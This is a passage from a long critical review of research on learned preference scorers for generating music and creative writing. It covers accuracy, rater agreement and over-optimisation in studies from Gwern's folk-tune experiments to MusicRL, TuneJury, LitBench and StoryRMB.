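Gwern mainly suspected that he had too few ratings. For style, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 choices among four continuations, which carried up to 10,000 bits, while Gwern's 7,429 choices between two tunes carried at most 7,429. In another experiment, which supports him more strongly, they replaced the human raters with a classifier that always chose the continuation most like a positive review. Their model, with 124 million parameters, took 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as one trained on the classifier directly. So a model about the size of Gwern's needed several times as many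 choices as he had to learn a much simpler preference from a perfectly consistent rater.

But more ratings might not have been enough. Stiennon and colleagues gained more accuracy from doubling the size of their scorer than from doubling the number of comparisons, but Gwern's two consumer graphics cards limited him to the smallest model. He guessed that music might need one to ten million ratings. At two a minute, even one million would take more than 8,000 hours, so he suggested asking the public for ratings.

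Gwern also blamed how the tunes were paired. The raters in the OpenAI work compared continuations of the same passage, while he compared tunes that had nothing in common. If two tunes share their first eight bars, a listener's choice between them must depend on what follows, but a choice between unrelated tunes could be due to the rhythm, the melody or the ending. He compares shared openings to the use of identical twins in experiments, which can give the same answer with far fewer people.

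The analogy is doubtful. Twins are useful because differences between people obscure the effect of a treatment, but differences between tunes are what the scorer has to learn. Two nearly identical tunes will have nearly equal scores, so the choice between them is almost random. Comparing tunes with the same opening also gives no direct information about how to rank tunes with different openings, and Gwern needed to rank those because he wanted to generate tunes from scratch.

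*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with language models and found that comparisons between answers to different prompts trained better scorers than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the opposite of what Gwern expected. The advantage shrank as answers to the same prompt became more varied. Folk tunes may behave differently, but the lack of shared openings now seems unlikely to have caused the problem.

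Gwern's doubts about the automatic ratings are easier to defend. Those ratings made up 71% of the data, and they could train the scorer to detect broken tunes but not to predict which ones he enjoyed. A scorer that got every automatic pair right and guessed on all the others would be 85% accurate, so a good overall figure would not show that it could predict his taste. The damage may have been limited, because a pair that the network already predicts correctly and with confidence barely changes its weights. Once the scorer could detect broken tunes, the automatic pairs should have had little further influence.

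Finally, Gwern had set the learning rates and other options from experience. The scorer usually took less than an hour to train, so he could have tried a few hundred combinations. He later wondered whether a different learning rate would have worked. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, would have spared him much of the tuning and instability, but it would still have learned his taste from the same few thousand choices.

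### Ranking first and choosing the comparisons

The scorer Gwern was using gives each tune a single number, so it can't put tune A above B, B above C, and C above A. He had worried that a network trained on separate pairs might do this and never form a consistent ranking. He also worried that it might memorise which tunes lost without learning what makes a tune good, and that could still have happened.

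Gwern's remedy was to estimate a score for every rated tune with a Bradley–Terry model and train the network to predict those scores. This helps little if each tune appears in only one comparison, as in his own rating sessions. Suppose that, before any ratings, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After one comparison, the most probable scores are about +0.34 for any winner and −0.34 for any loser, so the network would still learn only which tune won. Comparing each tune several times would spread the scores out, but would leave fewer ratings for new tunes. Gwern also suggested using the scorer's own predictions to improve the estimates, though these contain no new information about his taste. Developers still usually train scorers directly on comparisons.

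A ranking that includes uncertainty can also help choose the next comparison. Gwern's procedure starts with the tune that has the highest estimated score. It then draws a plausible score at random for every other tune, with a wider spread where the estimate is less certain, and asks the listener to compare the current best with the one with the highest drawn score. Most comparisons therefore involve tunes that might be the best.

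Ziegler and colleagues had also suggested choosing comparisons actively, and many researchers have since taken up the idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats it as designing an experiment on a limited budget, where one can choose the raters as well as the pairs. The results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random selection when training language models with direct preference optimisation, though it tested only one selection strategy and fairly small models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used 12 simulated control tasks, with a program in place of the human judge. Its active method matched or beat the other methods on most tasks, but did so badly on two that it compared poorly with random selection overall. In a separate test with human choices, none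 of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had more success with robots. They aimed questions at the features of a task that a person's earlier teaching had left unclear, and told the person which features to attend to. In simulation, the targeting beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions, and in a user study both the targeting and the explanations helped. Gwern was also short of ratings, but he had no list of the features that make a folk tune good.

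### Editing a tune with the scorer's gradient

Gwern's most radical proposal was to do without reinforcement learning and let the scorer edit the tunes. Training a network involves calculating how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The same method can keep the weights fixed and calculate how the score would change if the tune changed slightly. Inside the network, each token is a list of numbers. If x stands for all these numbers in a tune, one editing step is

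x ← x + η · ∇r(x)

where ∇r(x), the gradient, is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η is a small step size. After many steps, one converts the numbers back into notes. Each step can change any part of the tune, so the opening can still change to suit the ending. A generator that writes one token after another can't go back in this way.

Gwern also hoped to find the scorer's mistakes faster. A reinforcement-learning run could take a day and usually ended in one kind of bad tune. Editing 11 different tunes at once would probably produce several kinds of bad tune, which he could then rate. But this would mainly help train the scorer. If the scorer overrates repeated notes, editing tunes by following its gradient may well lead to repeated notes too.

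Converting the numbers back into notes is also difficult, because the edited values may not correspond to any sensible sequence of tokens. Gwern reports that attempts with other text models had run into this problem. He also points to PPLM, a method from Uber that follows the gradients of GPT-2 and a second network together to make a text more positive, for example, while keeping it plausible English. He thought a 2023 experiment with a small language model also seemed to work. These results suggest that the technique is feasible, but a positive tone is much easier to score than one listener's taste in music.

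Gwern later proposed a simpler method, which puts the ratings into the training text. After each passage, the text would list possible continuations from best to worst. A language model trained on such lists could write a new one, whose first item should be the best. He had earlier doubted that prompting a model for five-star work would succeed, because quality is subtler than genre or author. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a related idea by training language models to predict text given its score from a preference model. Of the five training objectives they compared, this gave the best balance between avoiding unwanted text and preserving the model's abilities. The unwanted text included offensive comments and buggy code, which are much easier to recognise than a dull tune. The method also still depends on a good scorer.

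## Music scored from crowd comparisons

Gwern guessed that a scorer for music might need at least a million ratings and suggested asking the public for them. Google had put MusicLM, a model that generates music from a written description, on a public test website. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) collected 300,000 comparisons from visitors to that site, about 40 times as many as Gwern made by hand, and trained a preference model on them.

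MusicLM works much like a language model, but its tokens stand for sound. Semantic tokens keep the piece coherent over time, and acoustic tokens carry the detail needed to rebuild the recording. A separate network, MuLan, turns descriptions and recordings into lists of numbers, with each description close to music that fits it. MusicLM generates its tokens from the numbers MuLan produces for the prompt.

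### Two automatic rewards and one from users

Cideron and colleagues trained MusicLM by reinforcement learning on three scores, two of them automatic. The first measures how well a clip matches its prompt by comparing MuLan's embeddings of the two. The second comes from a network that predicts how people would rate the clip's sound quality from 1 to 5. Three people rated each clip in the network's training data, with instructions to judge the sound quality and not the music.

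The third score came from the preference model. For each prompt, the website offered two 20-second clips and let the user give one a trophy, with no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers kept only the choices of users who had played both clips. They started the preference model from MusicLM's weights, because in early tests a network that started from random weights did no better than chance.

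The finished model picked the user's favourite in 60% of 15,000 held-out pairs. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for best-of-n, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the model's score and a user's taste. The automatic measures did worse, with prompt match picking the favourite 51.6% of the time and predicted sound quality 53.3%.

Removing the prompt from the preference model's input hardly changed its accuracy, but cutting the audio to three to five seconds reduced it to 56%. Sound quality is fairly constant within a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. The researchers conclude that users also cared about musical qualities that take longer to hear. This is reasonable, though cutting the audio could also remove flaws in sound quality, such as a burst of noise in the fifteenth second.

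The researchers hired raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles of music. For each of 101 prompts, three raters judged each pair of clips. Leaving out ties, the generator trained on the two automatic rewards beat the original MusicLM 83% of the time. With ties included, it won 65% of comparisons and lost 13%. The generator trained on users' choices beat MusicLM 74% of the time, and the two trained generators did about equally well against each other. The best version was trained first on the automatic rewards and then briefly on users' choices. It beat MusicLM 87% of the time, the automatic-reward version 66% and the user-choice version 62%.

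A scorer with 60% accuracy can still produce a generator that wins 74% of the time. The accuracy test used pairs of clips from the same generator, which were often about equally good, but training can shift every clip towards what the scorer rates highly until the difference is easy to hear.

The scorer still overestimated the improvement. During training, the average score rose from −1.5 to over 1.5, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% win rate. Raters heard a version from partway through the run, so its gap may have been smaller. Over-optimisation also began sooner with this score, within about 2,000 training steps, while the automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise.

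### Raters and users

Cideron and colleagues give several reasons to prefer users' choices to those of paid raters. Raters often live in different countries from the people who use the product, and musical taste varies between cultures. Users want to hear something they like, while raters are doing a job and need instructions, which can bias the results. Users' choices are also cheaper to collect, so a company can gather far more of them.

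They acknowledge that their own experiment has the reverse problem, since users provided the training data but selected raters judged the results. The raters' instructions mentioned the match to the prompt, the sound quality and the overall appeal. The automatic rewards measure the first two, which had little to do with users' choices. The test therefore probably favoured the generator trained on the automatic rewards, and users might well have ranked the two generators differently.

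### How often listeners agree

The MusicRL team also judged 156 of the users' pairs and agreed with the user on 60%, the same as the preference model's accuracy. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement. Its 31 annotators compared 4,027 pairs of clips, and a second round of judgements on 500 of those pairs matched the first 75.2% of the time on which clip was better music and 75.0% on which fitted the prompt better. Many of these choices were probably easier than those in MusicRL, because the clips came from 23 generators of very different quality, while both clips in a MusicRL pair came from one generator.

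*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller check on votes from Music Arena, a website where visitors choose between clips from two generators. Two of the researchers judged the same 30 pairs. One agreed with the visitors on 19 pairs and the other on 21, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 26. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that colleagues may share tastes that differ from the public's.

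A scorer's accuracy can exceed these agreement rates. If 85.5% of listeners prefer the same clip in every pair, two random listeners agree with probability 0.855² + 0.145², or 75%, but a scorer that always picks the popular clip is right 85.5% of the time. If listeners are instead unanimous about half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 75% of the time, but no scorer can do better than 75%. Agreement of 75% therefore implies a maximum accuracy between 75% and 86%. If the MusicRL team's taste is typical of users, agreement of 60% implies a maximum between 60% and 72%, so the MusicRL scorer may have had room to improve.

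### TuneJury, a scorer built from public data

Herremans and Roy point out that Google never released its 300,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues instead used 17,554 training pairs from four public collections. About 70% of the pairs came from AIME, a set of choices by crowdworkers. Another collection, SongEval, contained professional musicians' ratings of whole songs rather than comparisons, so the researchers created comparisons by pairing songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

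TuneJury uses existing networks to convert a clip and its prompt into 2,048 numbers, which a small new network turns into a score. Only the new network needs training. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, counting a tie as half a win for each clip, and trains in minutes on one graphics card.

TuneJury was 70.9% accurate on held-out pairs from the four collections. That total depends heavily on the mix of collections, since accuracy was 67.4% on AIME and 90.8% on SongEval, where the researchers had removed close comparisons. On 1,340 Music Arena votes in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, TuneJury was 71.9% accurate. Two rival scorers did slightly better, at 73.4% and 73.9%, and three others scored between 67% and 68%.

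Scorers of this kind can go out of date. TuneJury's training data ended in January 2026, and it agreed with only about 54% of Music Arena votes from February and March, when newer generators had joined the site. Kim and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a constant for each new generator to the scores of its clips. About 100 new comparisons were enough to estimate the constants and raise agreement by about five percentage points. This corrects a scorer that generally rates one generator's sound too high or too low. It doesn't improve best-of-n selection, because clips from the same generator all get the same constant and their ranking stays the same.

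### Three ways to use one score

Kim and colleagues then used TuneJury to improve the output of several generators without collecting more human judgements. First they tried best-of-n with four generators and up to 32 clips per prompt. The best score can't fall as n grows, but the gains shrank. Going from 4 clips to 8 raised the average best score by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the generator, while going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 0.06 to 0.14.

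The second method resembles Gwern's idea of editing a tune with the scorer's gradient. Many music generators start from random noise and turn it into music over a series of steps. The researchers followed the gradient back through these steps and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score, without changing the generator's weights. This avoids having to turn edited numbers back into notes, because the generator still produces the audio.

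The third method does change the weights. The researchers generated 900 clips and fine-tuned the generator on the 90 with the highest scores.

| Generator and method | TuneJury score | Distance from reference music | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, noise adjusted | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| SAO-small, noise adjusted | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
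| FluxAudio-S, fine-tuned | −0.26 → 0.11 | 1.76 → 2.04 | 0.092 → 0.120 |

*Results before and after optimisation, from Kim and colleagues. The reference music is a set of 706 real tracks, and a lower distance is better. The last row shows the middle of three learning rates.*

Adjusting the noise improved TangoFlux on all three measures. It also raised SAO-small's score, but SAO-small's clips moved away from the reference music and matched their prompts slightly less well. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the two generators' starting points. TangoFlux started with a very low score and was far from real music, so raising its score mostly meant fixing obvious faults. SAO-small had fewer such faults, and more of its gain came from sounds that the scorer overrates.

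The explanation fits what is known about over-optimisation, but two generators are not much evidence for it. Both ran with only eight steps from noise to music. SAO-small comes from work on fast generation, so this setting may have suited it better and made TangoFlux's starting point look worse than usual. TangoFlux still ended up further from the reference music than SAO-small, but the distances are hard to compare because the researchers used 100 prompts for one generator and 30 for the other.

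Fine-tuning FluxAudio-S made its clips match their prompts better but drift from the reference music. A higher learning rate increased both the score and the drift. When the researchers repeated the cycle at the lowest rate, the score collapsed, and by the third round it was below its starting value.

Kim and colleagues argue that this pattern is evidence that TuneJury has learned real preferences, since random noise wouldn't produce it. That seems too generous, because a scorer that only rewarded loudness would also push a generator away from real music. The measures in the table are also all automatic, so they can't show whether listeners would like the new clips more.

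### Prompts with lyrics and a reference clip

Besides a description, newer music generators accept lyrics or a recording whose style the new piece should follow. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark to test scorers on such prompts, with 125 pairs of clips for each combination of inputs. They also trained their own scorer, CMI-RM, and compared it with general-purpose models that can process audio. The table shows how often each one picked the clip that annotators thought fitted the prompt better.

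| Scorer | Text only | Text and lyrics | Text and audio | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM | 67.6% | 72.8% | 76.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 63.2% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 67.2% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 63.2% |

With 125 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so most of the small differences could be due to chance. CMI-RM's lead over Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni on the fullest prompts is large enough to take seriously, though newer general models may have narrowed it.

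Ma and colleagues call the combination of all three the hardest, but CMI-RM did best on it. One possible reason is that a reference recording gives a more definite target than a word like "upbeat", which can describe many kinds of music.

The researchers first trained CMI-RM on about 110,000 pairs of clips labelled by Qwen3-Omni. They had Qwen3-Omni judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdict changed. After this stage, CMI-RM correctly predicted which clip annotators found more musical in 70.8% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3-Omni itself. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts probably helped, and training on many labels tends to average out their errors. Fine-tuning on 6,647 human judgements then raised CMI-RM's accuracy to 78.2%.

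The researchers also used CMI-RM to pick the best of up to ten clips from two small generators. Listeners still preferred real recordings to the selected clips. For one generator, the best of ten was hardly better than the best of three.

### Combining automatic measures

*MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses three automatic measures in place of human comparisons. One compares the clip with its prompt, and another predicts production quality. The third measures coherence, using a network trained to fill in missing stretches of music. A clip counts as coherent if the network can confidently assign each moment to one of 1,024 types of sound it has learned.

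A simple average of the three measures could give a high score to a clip that sounds superb but ignores the prompt. The researchers therefore generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and looked for pairs in which one clip was better on all three measures. Its lead had to be larger than 95% of the differences between clips on one measure, and at least typical on the other two. They used 90,000 such pairs for direct preference optimisation. During training, they also wrote the winning clip's scores into its prompt so that they could later ask for exceptionally high scores. Korbak and colleagues did something similar with text.

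Professional annotators compared the results for 100 prompts, with five annotators judging each pair. The smaller trained generator's win rate against its own untrained version was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, with a margin of error of 12 points. Against Meta's MusicGen, the difference was only 2 points, well within the margin of error. A larger trained generator led its untrained version by 17 points.

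The coherence score was often high for silence and noise, much as Gwern's scorer rated repeated notes highly, so the researchers excluded clips that scored too high. The trained generators kept a steadier tempo, but their output was further from the reference recordings. On one standard measure, the distance rose from 2.7 to 6.5 for the smaller generator and from 5.0 to 11.3 for the larger one.

Ziv and colleagues also collected 32,000 human comparisons and found that training on them worked no better than using 32,000 automatic pairs. But they judged the results by automatic measures, including two they had used to choose the automatic pairs. The model trained on human comparisons scored slightly higher (7.21 against 7.11 on a ten-point scale) on predicted listener enjoyment, which they hadn't used to choose the pairs. The production-quality measure was also trained on human ratings, so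 the method still relied partly on people's judgements.

MusicRL is better evidence on this point because human raters judged its versions. The version trained on automatic rewards did at least as well as the one trained only on users' choices, and further training on users' choices improved it again. This suggests that automatic measures can help correct faults that nearly everyone dislikes, and that comparisons add information about which music people enjoy.

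### What a short clip and a single score leave out

Most of these comparisons involve very little music. In Ma and colleagues' data, the median clip lasted 30 seconds, and annotators listened to a median of 13.5 seconds before choosing. That is long enough to notice a bad mix or a dull riff, but too short to judge whether a chorus works when it returns after two minutes. Herremans and Roy note that musical form develops over minutes or even hours, and that scorers would need to follow it at every scale.

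TuneJury averages its description of the audio over the whole track, so a well-built song and a muddled rearrangement of the same passages could get similar scores. Longer recordings alone, such as the SongEval songs with their median length of about 3.4 minutes, wouldn't solve this.

A choice made after a few seconds also can't show how much someone will like a piece after hearing it many times. People often warm to a song after several hearings, or tire of one they liked at first. Herremans and Roy list exposure among the things that change musical preferences over time, along with growing expertise and cultural change. A scorer could learn about these changes only if the same people compared the same pieces again after listening to them for a while.

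People's tastes in music also differ. Cideron and colleagues give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean a retro guitar solo to one person and techno-pop to another. A scorer that has no information about the user must give each clip the same score for both people. The researchers suggest that smaller, carefully chosen sets of comparisons could help adapt a model to particular users, but Herremans and Roy describe personalisation in music generation as still largely unexplored.

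## Stories and prose: whether scorers recognise good writing

How well scorers judge stories depends heavily on the test. In one large collection of comparisons, the best scorers agree with readers about 78% of the time, but in another, standard scorers barely beat guessing. One might expect scorers to do well with stories because language models have learned from a vast amount of fiction, and because people can read a short story in a few minutes and judge it as a whole. Listeners in the music studies, by contrast, often chose after hearing only part of a short clip.

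### Votes from Reddit readers

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built the first collection from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers can upvote them. When two stories answer the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counts as the winner.

Raw vote counts are a poor guide because earlier stories have longer to collect votes and a one-vote lead means little. The researchers kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens. In each pair, the winner had to have been posted later and to lead by at least a quarter of its own vote total. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

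This left 2,480 test pairs, all posted from 2023 onwards, and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years. The test stories average 550 words. The filtered training set gave better results than two much larger ones, so filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small scorer trained on 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for posting time never got above about 65% on the test. Another, trained on over a million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, stopped at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

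Fein and colleagues first tested general chat models with no special training for the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, GPT-4.1 got 70%, and a small Llama model got 58%. A Bradley–Terry scorer built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78%, as did a judging model trained to name the winner without giving reasons. With 2,480 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the trained models' lead is probably real.

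The researchers also tested the scorer on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which wrote 64 for each of 40 prompts. They showed 46 crowdworkers the stories with the highest and lowest scores. The workers picked the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as the judge instead, did no better than chance.

This difference is small for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64, although Fein and colleagues take it as confirmation that the scorer works on new stories. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for best-of-n, the difference implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the scores and a reader's taste. On random pairs of these stories, the scorer would match a reader's choice about 52% of the time. The difference may be small partly because a chat model's 64 stories are much alike, which gives readers less to choose between.

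### Pairs labelled by experts

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test taste separately from correctness. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and science fiction to advertisements and product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

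Eleven annotators with experience evaluating creative work received eight hours of training, then marked the texts from 0 to 3. Competent but predictable texts got a 2, and texts original enough to publish got a 3. The benchmark included a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the two texts' marks differed by at least one point, and the texts weren't too different in length.

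Four standard scorers, which return only a number, averaged 52.7%. Fourteen general models without special training averaged 53.9%. Three judging models that write out their reasons before choosing averaged about 65% but varied widely. The best, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The table compares this model with the largest of the three and the best standard scorer.

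| Genre | RM-Mistral-7B (score only) | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (gives reasons) | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (gives reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 65.2 / 60.8 | 71.3 / 59.2 | 79.3 / 69.1 |
| Promotion and communication | 60.0 / 46.7 | 61.5 / 45.7 | 76.0 / 56.1 |
| Non-fiction | 54.8 / 63.8 | 63.5 / 57.5 | 91.4 / 78.7 |
| Fiction | 62.9 / 55.9 | 58.6 / 71.7 | 89.6 / 86.4 |
| Humour | 64.9 / 54.1 | 59.0 / 66.7 | 72.9 / 67.9 |
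| Poetry | 72.0 / 54.5 | 64.0 / 90.0 | 92.0 / 81.8 |
| Scripts | 78.3 / 72.7 | 52.2 / 54.6 | 85.9 / 72.7 |
| Role-playing | 44.8 / 46.1 | 65.5 / 69.2 | 65.5 / 84.6 |
| All pairs | 62.6 / 55.6 | 62.5 / 62.6 | 81.8 / 73.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent, English / Chinese, from Ying and colleagues.*

The best judge was strong on fiction in both languages. It was weakest on role-playing in English and on promotional writing in Chinese.

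Some of the differences between genres are probably due to chance. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that the genre has only about 11 pairs. Ying and colleagues stress that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but both figures occur in Chinese poetry, where they mean 2 and 9 correct choices out of 11.

The average of 52.7% also needs some care, partly because one of the four standard scorers, AceMath-7B, was built for mathematics. Its English results are identical in every genre to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, so one of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error. Ying and colleagues describe the average as statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but that isn't true of every scorer, since 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs is far more than luck would produce.

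The paper suggests that judging style may require written reasoning, but such reasoning evidently isn't enough. The 81.8% accuracy that the abstract gives for judging models that write out their reasons comes from one RM-R1 model in one language. Another RM-R1 model of the same size, built on a different version of Qwen, got only 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. OpenAI's o3, a general model that reasons at length before answering, got 48.1% and 42.0%.

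### Why the two results differ

The scorers that reached 78% had trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same website as the test, while those that averaged 52.7% had trained on other kinds of comparison. The gap therefore doesn't show that experts' taste is 25 points harder to predict than Reddit users'.

Two general models were tested on both sets, which allows a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on the English expert pairs, while o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%, so a gap of 13 to 22 points remains. Part of it may come from the instructions. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues tried several versions, some asking the model to predict upvotes, and kept the best one for each model family. Ying and colleagues used one standard set of instructions for the expert pairs.

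Their explanation is that preference training mostly teaches a scorer to detect errors, so it has little basis for comparing texts that have none. This is plausible for general-purpose scorers, but it doesn't explain the good results on LitBench. Fein and colleagues read 50 of its story pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence didn't generally distinguish the losing stories. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while many of the losers were dry or confusing. The expert labels also don't reflect only style, since the marking scheme gave a 1 to texts with awkward wording or in the wrong language, and the losing English texts averaged 1.6.

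Another explanation is that upvotes measure popularity. The scorer that stopped at 65% shows that posting time affects them. Fein and colleagues add that people upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A scorer trained on their votes may have learned this audience's taste for twists and jokes, which could explain some of its lead over Claude. Running the same scorer on the expert-labelled pairs would show how much of its accuracy carries over to other readers.

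Disagreement among the experts can't be the main reason that standard scorers did so badly, at least for English. If the experts' labels were close to random, no judge could have matched 81.8% of them. The rule that two out of three annotators must agree is weaker evidence that the labels are consistent, because with only two texts to choose from, two annotators will always agree unless someone gives both texts the same mark.

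Differences in length may have inflated that 81.8%. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long winners account for much of the difference. Still, the lengths are much less closely matched than in LitBench, and a judge that favoured long texts might have benefited. Checking how often the longer text won would show how large that benefit could be.

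The gap most likely exists because the LitBench pairs are easier. Stories by many different amateurs vary more than chat-model texts already screened for errors, and general preference training does little to teach scorers to judge the differences that remain between those screened texts.

Later general models haven't done much better on the expert pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a new set of judges on 526 of them, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B 63.9%. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but made almost no difference to the other two.

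### Professional writers and edited drafts

Agreement on a fixed set of pairs is only indirect evidence that a scorer is useful. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, also tested whether professional writers liked what their scorer selected. They first combined five sets of writing preferences into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 judgements. Most general models did little better than chance on it. The researchers' scorer, trained on professional writers' edits of machine-written text, reached 74%.

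They then had a language model produce several revisions of a draft and used the scorer to rank them. Nine experienced writers preferred the version with the higher score 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. The increase suggests that the size of the gap is informative, as well as the order.

In *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the same scorer picked the best of four stories 24.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Those stories average about 3,000 words and come from different authors. The scorer had learned from edits to existing text, and that training apparently doesn't help much in choosing between whole stories.

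### Stories by people and by machines

Xia and colleagues' benchmark, StoryRMB, contains 1,133 sets of four stories. GPT-4o was the best existing model, picking the winner in 66.3% of sets. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a standard scorer, picked it in 31.0%. StoryReward-Qwen, a new scorer that the researchers trained for stories, picked it in 75.0%.

These figures can be converted roughly to pairwise accuracies by assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the winner's centred higher than the others. On that assumption, 31% corresponds to about 56% on pairs, 66% to about 83%, and 75% to about 88%. Skywork's converted figure is close to the 53.1% that a version of it scored on the English expert pairs.

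Language models helped to choose many of the winners, so the high figures for GPT-4o and StoryReward don't mean that story preferences are easy to predict. In 624 of the sets, machines wrote all four stories. Four language models scored them, and in the 394 sets where the models broadly agreed, people only checked the resulting ranking. If an annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. People ranked the stories themselves in the other 230 sets.

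Each of the remaining 509 sets has one human-written story from r/WritingPrompts and three machine-written ones. The researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm this. They dropped 91 sets in which the annotators were unsure.

Existing scorers did much worse on the sets with a human story. One automatic method picked the winner in 94% of the all-machine sets but only 54% of the others. Xia and colleagues conclude that scorers tend to favour machine-written stories, which would make them poor guides for a generator meant to write more like a person. But the labels probably exaggerate the contrast. The 94% partly reflects agreement between language models. In the other sets the human story is always labelled the winner, so a scorer with even a slight bias towards machine prose is repeatedly marked wrong.

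The researchers first tried to correct this bias by training a scorer on pairs in which a human story beat a machine-written one, but it got less than 30% on the benchmark. They suspect that it had learned superficial signs of human writing, which don't help to pick the better of two human stories or of two machine-written ones.

They therefore made the two sides of each pair more alike. In about 30,000 pairs, a language model produced the loser by rewriting part of the human story for the worse, for instance by spoiling the ending. In another 10,000, language models wrote both stories, but the model that wrote the winner had been given the human version. About 6,000 pairs used two human stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and the more widely read one counted as the winner. In most of the rest, a language model chose the winner.

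The Douban popularity data may be only slightly more useful than pairs in which the larger of two models wrote the winner. When the researchers replaced the Douban pairs with these, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.9%. Replacing the rewritten stories reduced it to 69.9%.

StoryReward-Qwen may still be biased towards surface features. Xia and colleagues found that very short and very long sentences occurred 12% more often in the stories it chose than in the benchmark's winners. They suggest that the scorer treats uneven sentence length as a sign of quality. If so, a generator trained to maximise its scores might learn to add short sentences to a dull story.

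The best evidence for StoryReward comes from a best-of-16 test. Llama-3.1-70B generated 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Each scorer then selected the story it scored highest. StoryReward's selection ranked below a rival scorer's in fewer than 30% of cases.

People did all the ranking, so this result doesn't depend on language models' judgement. But it only compares scorers with one another, and doesn't show how much selection improved the stories or how close StoryReward's gain came to what perfect judgement would have achieved.

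### Teaching a judge what to look for

In LitBench, training a judging model to write an explanation before choosing lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%. The model had learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which itself judged only 70% of the test pairs correctly. The drop may therefore reflect flaws in those explanations more than a problem with reasoning in general. Two projects from 2026 give the judge more guidance on what to consider.

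Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, have a judge model list criteria for each request before it compares two texts. It might list warmth, originality and brevity for a wedding message, and suspense for a thriller. They trained the judge on LitBench's training pairs and 6,000 comparisons of short Chinese greetings, swapping the order of the two texts half the time so that it wouldn't learn to favour the first.

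The judge reached 80.7% on LitBench with 8 billion parameters and 77.6% with 1.7 billion. These figures almost certainly measure agreement with upvotes, although Wei and colleagues label them as agreement with commercial language models. The figures they give for other models exactly match those Fein and colleagues reported for upvotes, so the 80.7% can be compared with the earlier 78%. The improvement may not come from the criteria, because the new judge also started from a newer language model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 68.8% before it was trained as a judge.

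The researchers then used the judge to train a generator. The generator writes six responses to a request, and the judge compares each one with another from the same six. A response gets 2 points for winning and −2 for losing. The generator also loses 5 points if it makes a plan for a short piece or fails to make one for a long piece. This penalty is larger than the 4-point difference between winning and losing, so following the rule about plans affects the score more than writing the better text.

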